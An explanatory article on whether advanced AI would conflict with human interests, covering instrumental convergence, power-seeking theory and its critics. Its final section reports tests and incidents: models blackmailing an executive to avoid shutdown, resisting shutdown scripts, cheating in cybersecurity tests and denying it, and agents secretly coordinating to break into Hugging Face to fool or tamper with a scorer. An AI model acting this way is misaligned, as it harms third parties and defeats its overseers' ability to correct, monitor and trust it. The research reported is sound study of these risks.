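# Conflict of interest between humanity and advanced AI, and whether catastrophe can be prevented

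## What a conflict of interest between humans and machines would be

Two parties have a conflict of interest when one can get more of what it pursues only if the other gets less, in some respect that matters to both. People have always had such conflicts with one another, over land, money and power. Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) argue that machines more capable than people would bring a new one, between humanity and the machines, and that it could end in human extinction. Others expect no clash, or expect people to prevent or settle it, and some think the scenario does not deserve serious attention. (In law and business the phrase has a narrower meaning: an official's private stake pulls against a duty. That meaning plays no part in the debate about AI.)

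People worried about machines taking control before computers existed. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler predicted in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world and that people would be to them what horses and dogs are to people. The mathematician Alan Turing cited Butler's novel *Erewhon* in 1951 when he wrote that at some stage we should expect machines to take control. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that staying in operation and gaining resources help with almost any goal. This thesis, now known as instrumental convergence, became the standard reason for expecting conflict between humans and machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the case in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and public figures such as the physicist Stephen Hawking took it up.

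### How a machine can have interests

It is not obvious that a computer program can have interests. In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) described a way to treat a machine as having goals while leaving open what goes on inside it. He imagined a person trying to predict a chess computer's next move. In principle, the player could trace the electricity through the circuits and apply the laws of nature (the physical stance), or read the program and follow its instructions, assuming that nothing breaks (the design stance). By 1971 the best chess programs were already too complex for either method to be practical, even for their designers. The player could still use the intentional stance, which means assuming that the computer has certain goals, such as checkmate and winning pieces, and certain information about the board, and then working out the most rational move.

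Dennett argued that this method assumes little about the computer. The predictions are the same whether one calls the things ascribed to it beliefs and desires or "Intentional whatnots", whatever it is made of, and whether or not it is conscious. He wrote that a player who dislikes this vocabulary can refuse to apply it to the computer and "accept its checkmates". The method fails when the machine is poorly designed, because the machine will then not make the move that a rational player would.

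On this reading, an AI system's *interest* is whatever the system reliably acts to bring about. To say a system has an interest in this sense is not to claim that it feels or wants anything. Philosophers have defended similar accounts of desire itself. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) covers Robert Stalnaker's theory, on which an agent desires an outcome if it is inclined to do whatever would probably produce that outcome, supposing that its beliefs are correct.

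Dennett was willing to apply the intentional stance even to a thermostat, which on this view closes a switch because it "wants" the room at 65 degrees. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposed a stricter condition for attributing goals. An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and an account of its physiology is unlikely to reveal what those movements have in common. Attributing a goal to the animal does reveal this, so the goal helps explain its behavior. A thermostat has one mechanism and one response, so a description of the switch already covers everything it does. By this test, an AI agent has an interest in an outcome if it keeps reaching that outcome by different routes as circumstances change, including routes nobody planned.

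Some people object that this standard for agency is too easy to meet. If anything that an observer can usefully predict in this way counts as an agent, then agency seems to depend on the observer. List (2025) responds to this objection in *Can AI systems have free will?* by amending the method. He argues that success in explaining a system by its goals is evidence that the system really is an agent, but does not make it one. Similarly, the success of explanations that use gravity is evidence that gravity exists.

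*AI and World Models* (2026) objects more bluntly that a language model (the kind of program that produces a chatbot's text) has no beliefs, feelings or intelligence, and that users go wrong because people instinctively see a mind in anything that can converse. This is a good warning against crediting chatbots with feelings, but it doesn't undermine the behavioural definition, because a program with no inner life can still win the chess game. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the intentional stance as a practical strategy that assumes nothing about the real nature of the system. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) recommends it for that reason, as a way to describe AI behaviour precisely without exaggerated philosophical claims.

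Another doubt concerns stability, because a language model may give one user an answer that contradicts the one it gave another. Critics call such systems "stochastic parrots", meaning that their output fits the input statistically and reflects no lasting internal state. In reply, List draws on the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, who observe that an accurate representation of the world helps in predicting text, so training for prediction alone might produce internal states that function as beliefs. Whether a given system has such states is then largely an empirical question.

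The difficulty that seems most serious to methodical observers of AI behaviour is the practical one of working out what a system's goals are. When a dog runs to a kitchen counter, we can infer that it believes there is food there, because we already know that dogs like food. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) contrasts this with language models, where observers are unsure of both the goals and the beliefs, so a single act fits many combinations of the two. In pure conversation, there is not even a clear line between what a model does and what it merely asserts. A claim about what an AI system pursues therefore needs evidence from many varied situations, and one or two striking transcripts are not enough.

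### What the conflict need not involve

Hawking gave the best-known illustration in October 2015, when he answered questions from the public on Reddit. A teacher of AI and robotics had complained that the media presented the danger as "evil AI". Hawking agreed, and said in his answer, reproduced in Tegmark's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (2015), that the real risk is competence, not malice. You probably do not step on ants out of hatred, he wrote, but if you are in charge of a hydroelectric project and the water will cover an anthill, "too bad for the ants". He repeated the example in his last book, where he also warned that AI could develop a will "in conflict with ours", according to the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018).

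The anthill case fits the definition of a conflict of interest exactly, because the more of the valley the reservoir fills, the less is left for the nest. Yet the builders bear the ants no ill will, and would gladly move the dam a metre if they lost nothing by it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) say the most important form of the danger is that an AI system might harm people as a by-product, for instance by consuming resources they need. They add that a system need not be conscious to be a threat, since developers already train AI to pursue complex strategies, whether or not it experiences anything.

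In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein uses "war" for large-scale, sustained violence in pursuit of some goal. Drawing on the bargaining model of war, he stresses that most conflicts do not end in war, because war destroys things that both sides could have shared. He also sets aside cases where one side is vastly stronger, as with humans and an ant colony, because the weaker side cannot do enough damage to make bargaining worthwhile. The absence of war is therefore poor evidence of safety, since it can mean either that the parties have struck a deal or that one of them never had the means to resist.

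Parties with a conflict of interest can also have some objectives in common. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts situations by how far the parties' objectives agree. At one extreme, the objectives are identical and there is no conflict of interest, but the parties can still fail to coordinate. One of the paper's experiments paired a language model trained on American driving rules, which require drivers to pull right for an emergency vehicle, with one trained on Indian rules, which require them to pull left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. At the other extreme are games like chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss and there is nothing to negotiate.

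Most real cases fall in between, with something to gain from agreement and something to fight over. In an 1863 letter, Butler wrote that machines depended on people for repair and reproduction, and people depended on machines for innumerable benefits, so that "our interests are inseparable from theirs". He nevertheless ended the letter by calling for war to the death against every machine, because he thought people were growing more subservient to them day by day. Both parts of the letter can be right, and the outcome depends on the balance between shared and opposed interests and on what each party can do without the other.

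Hammond and colleagues define *conflict* as any outcome, in a mixed situation of this kind, that could have been better for one party without being worse for another. Economists would say such an outcome falls short of the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes that can't be improved in this way. The definition covers overfishing as well as lawsuits and wars, and Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that other writers use the word more narrowly.

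To see the difference between the two notions, suppose that people and AI systems draw on the same power stations, which produce 100 units of electricity.

| Outcome | People | AI systems | Room to improve for one at no loss to the other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed division | 60 | 40 | No |
| Fight that damages the power stations | 45 | 30 | Yes |
| AI systems take everything | 0 | 100 | No |

Every row involves a conflict of interest, because with the stations intact, each extra unit for one side comes from the other. Only the fight is a conflict in the sense used by Hammond and colleagues, since the agreed division would have been better for both sides. The outcome in the last row wastes nothing and lies on the Pareto frontier, but it leaves people with no electricity. A theory of how rational parties avoid waste is therefore not enough to protect the weaker party from catastrophe.

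### Misalignment, superintelligence and catastrophe

*Misalignment* is a difference between the aims an AI system pursues and those its developers or users intended. It can arise because modern AI systems learn their aims indirectly, from the behaviour developers reward during training, rather than having goals written into them line by line. Goldstein describes two ways this can go wrong. The reward may not match what the developers intended, or the system may learn an aim that matches their intentions in training but not in new situations. His early example of a misaligned system is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that soon began posting racist and sexist messages on Twitter, although its makers had trained it to behave well.

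A misaligned AI system does not necessarily have a conflict of interest with people. One with an unintended preference for some harmless phrase, for example, threatens nobody. Conflict can also arise without misalignment. A system that faithfully serves one government may be in sharp conflict with everyone else, and Hammond and colleagues point out that aligning each AI agent with its own user will not prevent conflict if the users' interests diverge.

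*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do most of the work people do, at about human level. Some definitions are stricter than others. Goldstein requires systems that can substitute for human labour across a wide range of the economy, whereas Rendall and colleagues require systems that at least match the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. They note that a few researchers think AGI has already arrived, and part of that disagreement is surely about the definition. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Rendall and colleagues suggest it could be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. AGI near human level might resemble a rival state, with reasons to negotiate, but a superintelligence might have no more reason to negotiate with us than dam-builders have to negotiate with ants.

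An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's power over its own future. Such a loss could occur even if people survive and live well. Butler thought people ruled by machines would probably be better off than in their "present wild state", like well-kept horses, but this would still be an existential catastrophe if they could never again decide their own affairs. Bostrom's older definition of existential risk refers to the extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life", so it is debatable whether it covers a future where machines flourish and people do not. Under the definition used here, which concerns human interests, such a future is a catastrophe.

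### The argument in five premises

With these terms in hand, the case for expecting catastrophe comes to five premises:

1. Advanced AI will pursue aims of its own.
2. Some of those aims will clash with human interests.
3. AI will have the power to prevail.
4. People and AI will not settle the clash peacefully on terms that people can live with.
5. Nobody will prevent this in time.

An AI has "aims of its own" if it reliably acts to bring about something that the people responsible for it did not intend or would now like to stop. It does not have to rebel or become conscious. "AI" may mean one system, many copies of one system or a loose collection of different ones.

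Every premise is disputed. The computer scientist Yann LeCun rejects the first, arguing that superintelligent machines will have no drive to preserve themselves unless someone programs it in. Against the premise of a clash, Rendall and colleagues cite the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's suggestion that a superintelligence might pursue the values we would embrace if we were impartial and ideally rational. The political scientist James Fearon gives reason to doubt that AI could prevail. He argues that even superintelligence would struggle with the countermeasures that protect a nuclear deterrent, though he is discussing a state using AI against its rivals. The engineer Eric Drexler offers hope of a peaceful settlement, because abundance might largely remove scarcity as a source of conflict. On prevention, Rendall and colleagues themselves think that China and the United States have a vital interest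 in averting a race to superintelligence and could work together on safety research.

The conclusion needs all five premises, so refuting any one of them defeats this argument, though not every other argument for worrying about AI. The premises are also connected. Goldstein remarks that the losses from conflict shrink as the gap in power widens, so the more confident we are that AI could win, the less we can rely on the prospect of those losses to make it compromise.

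These disputes are unresolved, and how to treat the danger in the meantime is a separate question. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and concluded, as Rendall and colleagues report, that it is hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Someone who accepts this might dismiss the danger as too improbable or too remote, try to quantify it, or use scenario planning, which tests plans against several plausible futures without betting on one. The choice does not depend only on whether one accepts the premises, and Rendall and colleagues hold that even someone who thinks the fears are probably unfounded would be foolish to ignore the danger.

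## Why advanced AI might want things that clash with human interests

The first two premises are that advanced AI will pursue aims of its own and that some of those aims will clash with human interests. Both began as theory, years before there were AI systems capable enough to test them on. Part of the theory concerns what a very capable machine would do given almost any aim, and the rest concerns which aims training is likely to give it.

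### Intelligence and aims

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final aim, meaning an aim pursued for its own sake. He calls this the *orthogonality thesis*. An extremely intelligent agent could, for example, care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom therefore rejects a common reason for optimism, that a truly intelligent machine would see that harming people is wrong.

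The thesis depends on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, which a planner can apply to any end. He uses Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares normally about his own future pain, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. Parfit, a philosopher, thought this irrational, but the man could still plan his life very well, booking every painful operation for a Tuesday. Similarly, Bostrom argues that even if some moral truths would motivate any fully rational being, a machine might be very good at planning and lack whatever ability it takes to grasp them.

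He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to have complicated aims, and a system that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

All this concerns only what is possible and gives no reason to think that the machines people build will have bizarre aims. Bostrom accepts that people might build a superintelligence that values human welfare, though in 2012 he thought one that only calculates digits of pi would probably be easier to build. That guess looks less certain now that developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, from which the models learn human concepts, including moral ones. Still, a system can learn these concepts without adopting human aims.

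### Why different aims favour the same means

Even if a superintelligence could have almost any aim, some of its behaviour may be predictable, because very different aims favour the same means. This is called instrumental convergence. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would try to improve themselves, protect themselves from harm, stop others from altering their goals, and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives" and said they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

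Bostrom gives a similar list. A machine that stays in operation can keep working towards its aim, so it has a reason to avoid being shut down. If its aim changes, it will stop working towards the old one, so its current aim gives it a reason to resist the change. It also has a reason to seek greater intelligence, better technology and more resources, because these help with nearly any aim.

None of this requires a survival instinct. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that people have no urge to fill in tax returns but do it because trouble with the authorities would get in the way of most things they want.

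There are exceptions here too. An agent might change its own aims so that others will trust it to keep a bargain, and an agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for more intelligence of its own. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) therefore claims only that resources and continued operation could become useful to a system, depending on its objective and constraints. It does not follow that every capable AI must seek power.

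### Counting possible aims

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove part of the case that Omohundro and Bostrom had made in words. They considered agents in simple mathematical worlds with a finite number of states. A reward function gives every state a number, and the agent always takes the course of action that earns the most reward.

Suppose a machine must choose whether to let its operators switch it off. If it is switched off, the world settles permanently into outcome A. If it stays on, it can bring about B, C or D, whichever it prefers. We know only that it ranks the four outcomes in some order. A comes first in 6 of the 24 possible orders, and B, C or D comes first in the other 18. The machine therefore has a reason to stay on in three quarters of the possible orders, although it places no value on survival itself in any of them.

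Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this. They considered every way of reassigning a reward function's values among the possible states. For an agent that cares about its average reward over the long run, at least as many of the resulting reward functions favour ending up somewhere else as favour ending up in any one dead end, provided that there is somewhere else to go. In their example, the video game Pac-Man, the game ends if a ghost catches the player, whereas a player who stays alive can reach thousands of other situations. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most look nothing like the game's scoring system.

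They define *power* as an agent's ability to achieve its goals, averaged over all the goals it might have. Suppose the reward for each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent with only one available outcome gets a reward of 1/2 on average. One that can choose the better of two gets 2/3, and one that can choose the best of three gets 3/4. So an agent with more options has more power in this sense, whatever it turns out to want.

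The proofs cover only perfect decision-makers in finite worlds that they can fully observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems are rarely perfect. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the results extend from avoiding shutdown to taking resources at the expense of others.

### Whether trained aims resemble random ones

Turner and colleagues acknowledged that developers do not choose a machine's aims at random and usually try to specify a good reward function. They added that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

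Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks the difficulty is much more serious than that. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. If we swap the numbers, he becomes a robber, but being able to swap them on paper does not mean he was ever close to becoming a robber. If we added blackmail and murder to his options, most ways of shuffling the numbers would favour a crime, but he would be no more dangerous than before. Thorstad argues that the same holds for an AI system with a reasonable, if imperfect, ability to learn values.

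The count also depends on how one divides up the outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that a machine can enter but never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. Suppose that, in the four-outcome example, the off switch led to ten different dreams instead of to outcome A. Ten of the 13 outcomes would then lie in Dreamland, and most aims would favour going there. If defenders of the argument accept this, then adding dreams is an easy way to make machines harmless. If they reply that a clever machine would see little difference between ten idle dreams and being off, they give up the method of counting that produced the three quarters.

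Thorstad also objects that an agent can find something useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Anyone arguing from instrumental convergence to catastrophe has to show that machines would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow is also sceptical. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he found that agents with randomly chosen desires would have some general biases, including one towards keeping options open. But according to Thorstad, Gallow argues that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options by leaving fewer others to interact with.

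The best reply is in Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which uses a randomly generated aim to represent our ignorance of a machine's aims. The argument therefore doesn't assume that training picks aims at random. If power is useful for most possible aims, then machines tend to seek it by default, and developers need to be confident that they have removed this tendency before they release a machine. Tarsney is undecided about how hard that will be.

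He also concedes that instrumental convergence often predicts little, especially about weak systems. If neither a fortune nor a seat in government would give an agent more power overall than the other, for example, its choice between them depends on what it wants. The prediction is firmer for an agent with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, the kind people fear most, because that power would let it bring about whichever outcome it ranks highest.

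These exchanges leave the argument weaker than Bostrom's wording suggests, but they do not refute it. Ignorance about a machine's aims is a reason to worry only while the ignorance lasts, so the argument's strength depends largely on how well developers can control and check what a system learns in training.

### How training can produce aims nobody intended

Training can go wrong because developers reward something close to, but not exactly, what they want. Thorstad, who doubts the larger argument, gives two examples. One program was supposed to water tomatoes and was rewarded for seeing fewer dry ones, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one and was rewarded based on the height of the red block's top when it let go, so it stood the red block on end and let it fall.

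*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compares specifying how an AI should behave to writing laws. It seems impossible to separate right from wrong conduct without listing every case. People with a motive to find loopholes work hard to find them, and a more capable machine would presumably find more.

An AI can also learn the wrong aim even when that aim fits its training perfectly. One program that was trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys for their own sake, and where keys were plentiful it ignored the chests. Another, trained to harvest trees where they were abundant, learned to chop as fast as possible, which led to deforestation in new surroundings. During training, the intended aim and the learned one produced much the same behaviour, so good results could not reveal the difference.

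Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, base their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) on this gap. They argue that AI is grown, not crafted, and that you do not get what you train for. They compare training to human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who found energy-rich food, and those ancestors came to like sweet things. Their descendants then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Nobody who knew only what evolution had selected for would have predicted that. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence's aims to be just as loosely connected to its training, and they think a world arranged to suit those aims would have no place for people.

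But developers, unlike evolution, can look ahead and test a design against a purpose. Thorstad adds that many of the known failures come from very simple programs, whereas a language model has learned from text on nearly every subject. He tested GPT-4o, by then far from the best model available, on a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone alive tumours to run medical trials. Asked whether it would do this, GPT-4o answered no and gave the correct moral reasons.

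His test shows that the model could produce the right answer, which the tomato-watering program could not have done. But a conversation is weak evidence of what a system would pursue if it had real power to act.

In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, September 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist describes AI as "grown more than designed" and worries most about whether systems will hold to human principles in situations unlike those in their training. He sees a weakness in each of developers' two main methods. Rewarding good behaviour is very effective on average, but it depends on how well the training covered the situations that come up later. Developers can also steer a model towards the well-behaved parts of what it learned from human writing, but if they then train it hard enough on very difficult tasks, it can learn to bend its decent-sounding reasoning to reach the goal. Pachocki reports real progress,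 but he expects that "some agents will be pursuing their own objectives".

This is evidence for the first premise from someone with an inside view of the most advanced systems. It supports the second premise less, because an unintended aim may be harmless.

### How self-preservation could lead to conflict

Bengio and colleagues explain that a machine with no ill will could come into conflict with people by trying to preserve itself. They expect this drive to emerge through instrumental convergence. Some people might also deliberately build it in, because they would be happy to see AI replace humanity or because they want a more human-like companion.

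A machine that strongly aims to preserve itself has a reason to stop people from switching it off. It would be safer if it did not depend on people, and safest if no people were left to threaten it. While it was weaker than its makers, it would do best to hide its aims and behave well, and any deal it made with them would probably last only until it was strong enough to take over. If it knew that a newer version was about to replace it, it might act early, even if it was unsure that its plan would work.

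The risk of conflict depends largely on how strongly an AI prefers to stay on. A machine with only a slight preference has little to gain from a risky fight with its makers, and the argument from instrumental convergence does not establish how strong the preference would be. Bengio and colleagues themselves describe the likelihood of catastrophe as unknown.

### Whether people will stay in charge of the goals

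LeCun thinks people who reason this way are projecting human nature onto machines. According to *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026), he holds that AI systems will be subservient to people, however intelligent the systems become, because people set their goals. In a 2019 article, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador traced the urge to dominate to evolution. They argued that our ancestors had to compete to survive and machines did not, so there is no reason to expect intelligence by itself to produce a wish to rule.

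The orthogonality thesis supports LeCun's view in that it allows for brilliant machines with modest aims. But instrumental convergence does not require any urge to dominate, and the example of the chests and keys shows that a system may not learn the goal its developers set. LeCun proposes building machines that can act only to fulfil objectives their designers have built in, including safety limits. If that works, people will set the goals of those machines, but developers do not build today's leading systems that way.

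The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection needs only variation, some inheritance from one generation to the next, and differences in how well the variants spread, and that AI development has all three. He expects companies and armies under competitive pressure to hand more and more work to systems that need little supervision, and selfish traits to spread among those systems as they have in nature. Bengio and colleagues agree that competition between companies and between countries is selecting for more autonomous, and therefore more dangerous, AI.

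The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in 2025 that the selection of AI systems is more like animal breeding than natural selection. Developers choose which systems to keep and copy, and they can look ahead and select for docility and obedience. Boudry and Friederich argue that it is unclear whether selfish traits would win even in a ruthless market. They agree with Hendrycks, however, that natural selection could make AI systems very dangerous if the systems went feral and reproduced without human supervision.

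Mohseni's model helps show when the breeders would stay in control. It assumes that AI variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. A selfish variant leaves people nothing, so it spreads faster than a well-behaved one that leaves them a share, unless it faces a large enough penalty, such as its developers retiring it or its customers leaving. Suppose well-behaved systems leave people 20 percent of their resources, and monitors catch selfish variants half the time. If a selfish variant loses 30 percent of its resources when caught, its expected loss is 15 percent, which is less than the 20 percent a well-behaved one gives up, so it spreads. If it loses 60 percent when caught, its expected loss is 30 percent, and it dies out.

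Domestication works as long as breeders can tell a tame animal from one that is pretending. As AI systems get better at hiding their aims, monitors will catch them less often, and the penalties will have to be heavier. If the monitors are also AI systems, there is a tipping point as well, because each selfish variant among them makes detection less likely.

### Aims that can be satisfied and aims that cannot

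If a machine ends up with an aim that nobody intended, the severity of the conflict depends on whether a limited amount of resources could satisfy that aim. Suppose again that people and AI systems share 100 units of electricity. An AI system that needs only 40 units doesn't conflict over electricity with people who need the other 60. But a system that calculates digits of pi can always use another unit, so any electricity people keep is a loss to it.

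Mohseni puts this in mathematical form. Imagine an AI system that no longer needs people. It gives a weight *a* to their welfare and the remaining weight, 1 − *a*, to its own aim. People need a share *x* of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI, and that share is worth *b* to them. The system could have used it to produce *kx* of whatever it pursues, where *k* measures its capability. It will leave people the share only if

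*ab* ≥ (1 − *a*)*kx*, which means that *a* must be at least *kx* / (*kx* + *b*).

If *x* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.6, the weight on human welfare must be at least 0.14 when *k* is 1, 0.63 when *k* is 10, and 0.94 when *k* is 100. The numbers depend on the units, as Mohseni stresses, but the trend does not. As a machine with an insatiable aim becomes more capable, it has to care about people almost to the exclusion of that aim, or it will not leave them enough. If the aim is satiable, the value of extra resources to the machine levels off, so a more modest degree of care will do.

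The trend holds only if the machine's use for resources grows faster than people's needs shrink. Mohseni accepts that it may not, since technology may let people live on fewer resources. But people will always need some land, food and energy.

Bostrom explains why giving machines modest aims may not limit the resources they use. A machine whose only aim is to make 32 paperclips could make them, use more resources to check that there were 32, and then check again. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but if the machine lost nothing by using resources and had no better use for them, it would have no reason to stop. Similarly, a machine that cared about only one planet could use the rest of the universe to build defences for it.

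However, the machine would gain too little from a thousandth recount to go ahead if people would fight back, or if it gave even a little weight to their welfare. The same small deterrent might not stop a machine that calculates digits of pi, because that machine always has much more to gain.

An AI with satiable aims would still have some conflicts with people over things other than resources. A machine that wants only 32 paperclips, for example, has a reason to resist anyone who would change that number. Mohseni shows that if people also value the ability to correct AI, they need a machine that cares enough about them to accept correction, however little else it wants.

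## What tests and incidents show about the aims of current AI systems

Nobody has yet built a machine that could take control from people, but researchers can test whether existing systems accept correction and follow instructions. Since 2025, much of this work has put language models in invented situations and recorded what they did. In July 2026, a test of hacking skill turned into a real attack on another company, which gave researchers evidence that no invented situation could. In accounts of these cases, models "wanted" or "believed" things in Dennett's thin sense of those words.

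### Blackmail in an invented company

In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study in which Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models from several developers access to a fictional company's email. In the best-known version, the emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. that day and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. In other versions, nobody threatened to replace the model, but the company's new direction conflicted with the model's assigned goal, and some models leaked confidential documents to a competitor.

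Lynch and colleagues compared the models to a trusted employee who turns against an employer. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints a passage in which they attributed the harmful acts to deliberate strategic reasoning, not confusion. They also said they knew of no such case in real use.

The obvious objection is that the set-up was contrived. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that they had left the models few options besides failure and harm, and had placed the important facts unnaturally close together. An affair that comes to light hours before a shutdown resembles the plot of a thriller, and a model trained on a lot of fiction may simply have continued the story.

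One of their results counts against that reading. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 percent of runs when it stated that it thought the situation was real, compared with 6.5 percent when it stated that it was in a test. A model that was only playing along should not have blackmailed less often when it thought it was being tested. But a model's statements about its situation are an uncertain guide to why it acts, and the experiment provides almost no evidence of how often models would resort to blackmail in an ordinary office, where they could usually raise an objection instead.

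### Resistance to shutdown

In a simpler test, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) asked 13 leading models to solve a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

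Thorstad, in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), finds this unsurprising because the models had been told to finish a task and nothing suggested that the shutdown would do more than interrupt it. When Schlatter and colleagues told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but was still 72 percent in Grok 4. Resistance in Grok 4 fell to 2 percent only when they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else.

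Rajamanoharan and Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, then explained to three leading models that they could comply by continuing to request the next problem. According to Thorstad, this completely removed the resistance to shutdown. Telling the models that they had to shut down because they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system had the same effect. A system that valued its own survival should have resisted more after hearing that. The earlier resistance therefore looks more like confusion about instructions than an attempt to survive.

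Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but he thinks this is a long way from catastrophe. Nobody was harmed when a model resisted shutdown to solve another maths problem, and most of the stubborn resistance came from one of the 13 models. These points fairly limit what the experiment proves about motives, but they are less reassuring in practice, because an operator in an emergency may not have time to find wording that gets the model to shut down.

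### Breaking the rules to pass

Cheating is much better documented than blackmail or resistance to shutdown. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for it in cybersecurity tests in 2026. It counted a model as cheating if the model went outside the scope of the task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited, and no prompt encouraged this. All five leading models tested cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, 2026).

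The models' written reasoning makes it hard to attribute all of the cheating to honest confusion about which methods were allowed. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain’s safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. Some of the cheating could still be confusion, because a model in a hacking test is supposed to look for unexpected ways in. AISI used another language model to search the records for cheating, and it treats its figures as lower bounds because that model can miss cases.

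Before the events of July, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had been collecting similar cases from several sources. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 in which an AI agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone about it. In five incidents, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. But no agent had effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident.

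### The Hugging Face break-in

In early July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a hacking test. Each agent received a piece of software with a known weakness and had to use that particular weakness to retrieve a secret piece of data, the "flag". The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be broken in the prescribed way, so many of the agents had an impossible task.

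Some of the agents found a way to leave messages for one another. Others joined, and over several days the group broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR researchers and one from another research group, Redwood Research, later spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of those joined the attack.

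The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the correct flag for any task, so early press reports were wrong to assume that they were after the answers. They had read about ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, and would fail them for cheating. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it or tamper with it. But OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so they could have handed in their flags and passed.

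METR examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive was to learn about the scorer in about 60 percent of cases and to find solutions or records in about 30 percent, though the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

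Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. One that had hesitated went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Another reasoned that the task was impossible and its peers were already taking part in the attack, so "We should continue." In all the records METR searched, only a handful of agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

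METR itself acknowledges most of the weaknesses in these findings. OpenAI chose the period covered and could remove confidential material from the report, and its agreement with the investigators limited them to seven questions. The investigators had no access to the model behind about 95 percent of the activity. They relied on AI to read the records, inferred motives from what the agents wrote, and did not have time to check the list of motives in detail. Commenters on the online forum LessWrong objected that these terms made *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* too narrow, and one denied that it was independent. The main story is still fairly secure because OpenAI's separate account, which reflects badly on the company, matches it on the essentials.

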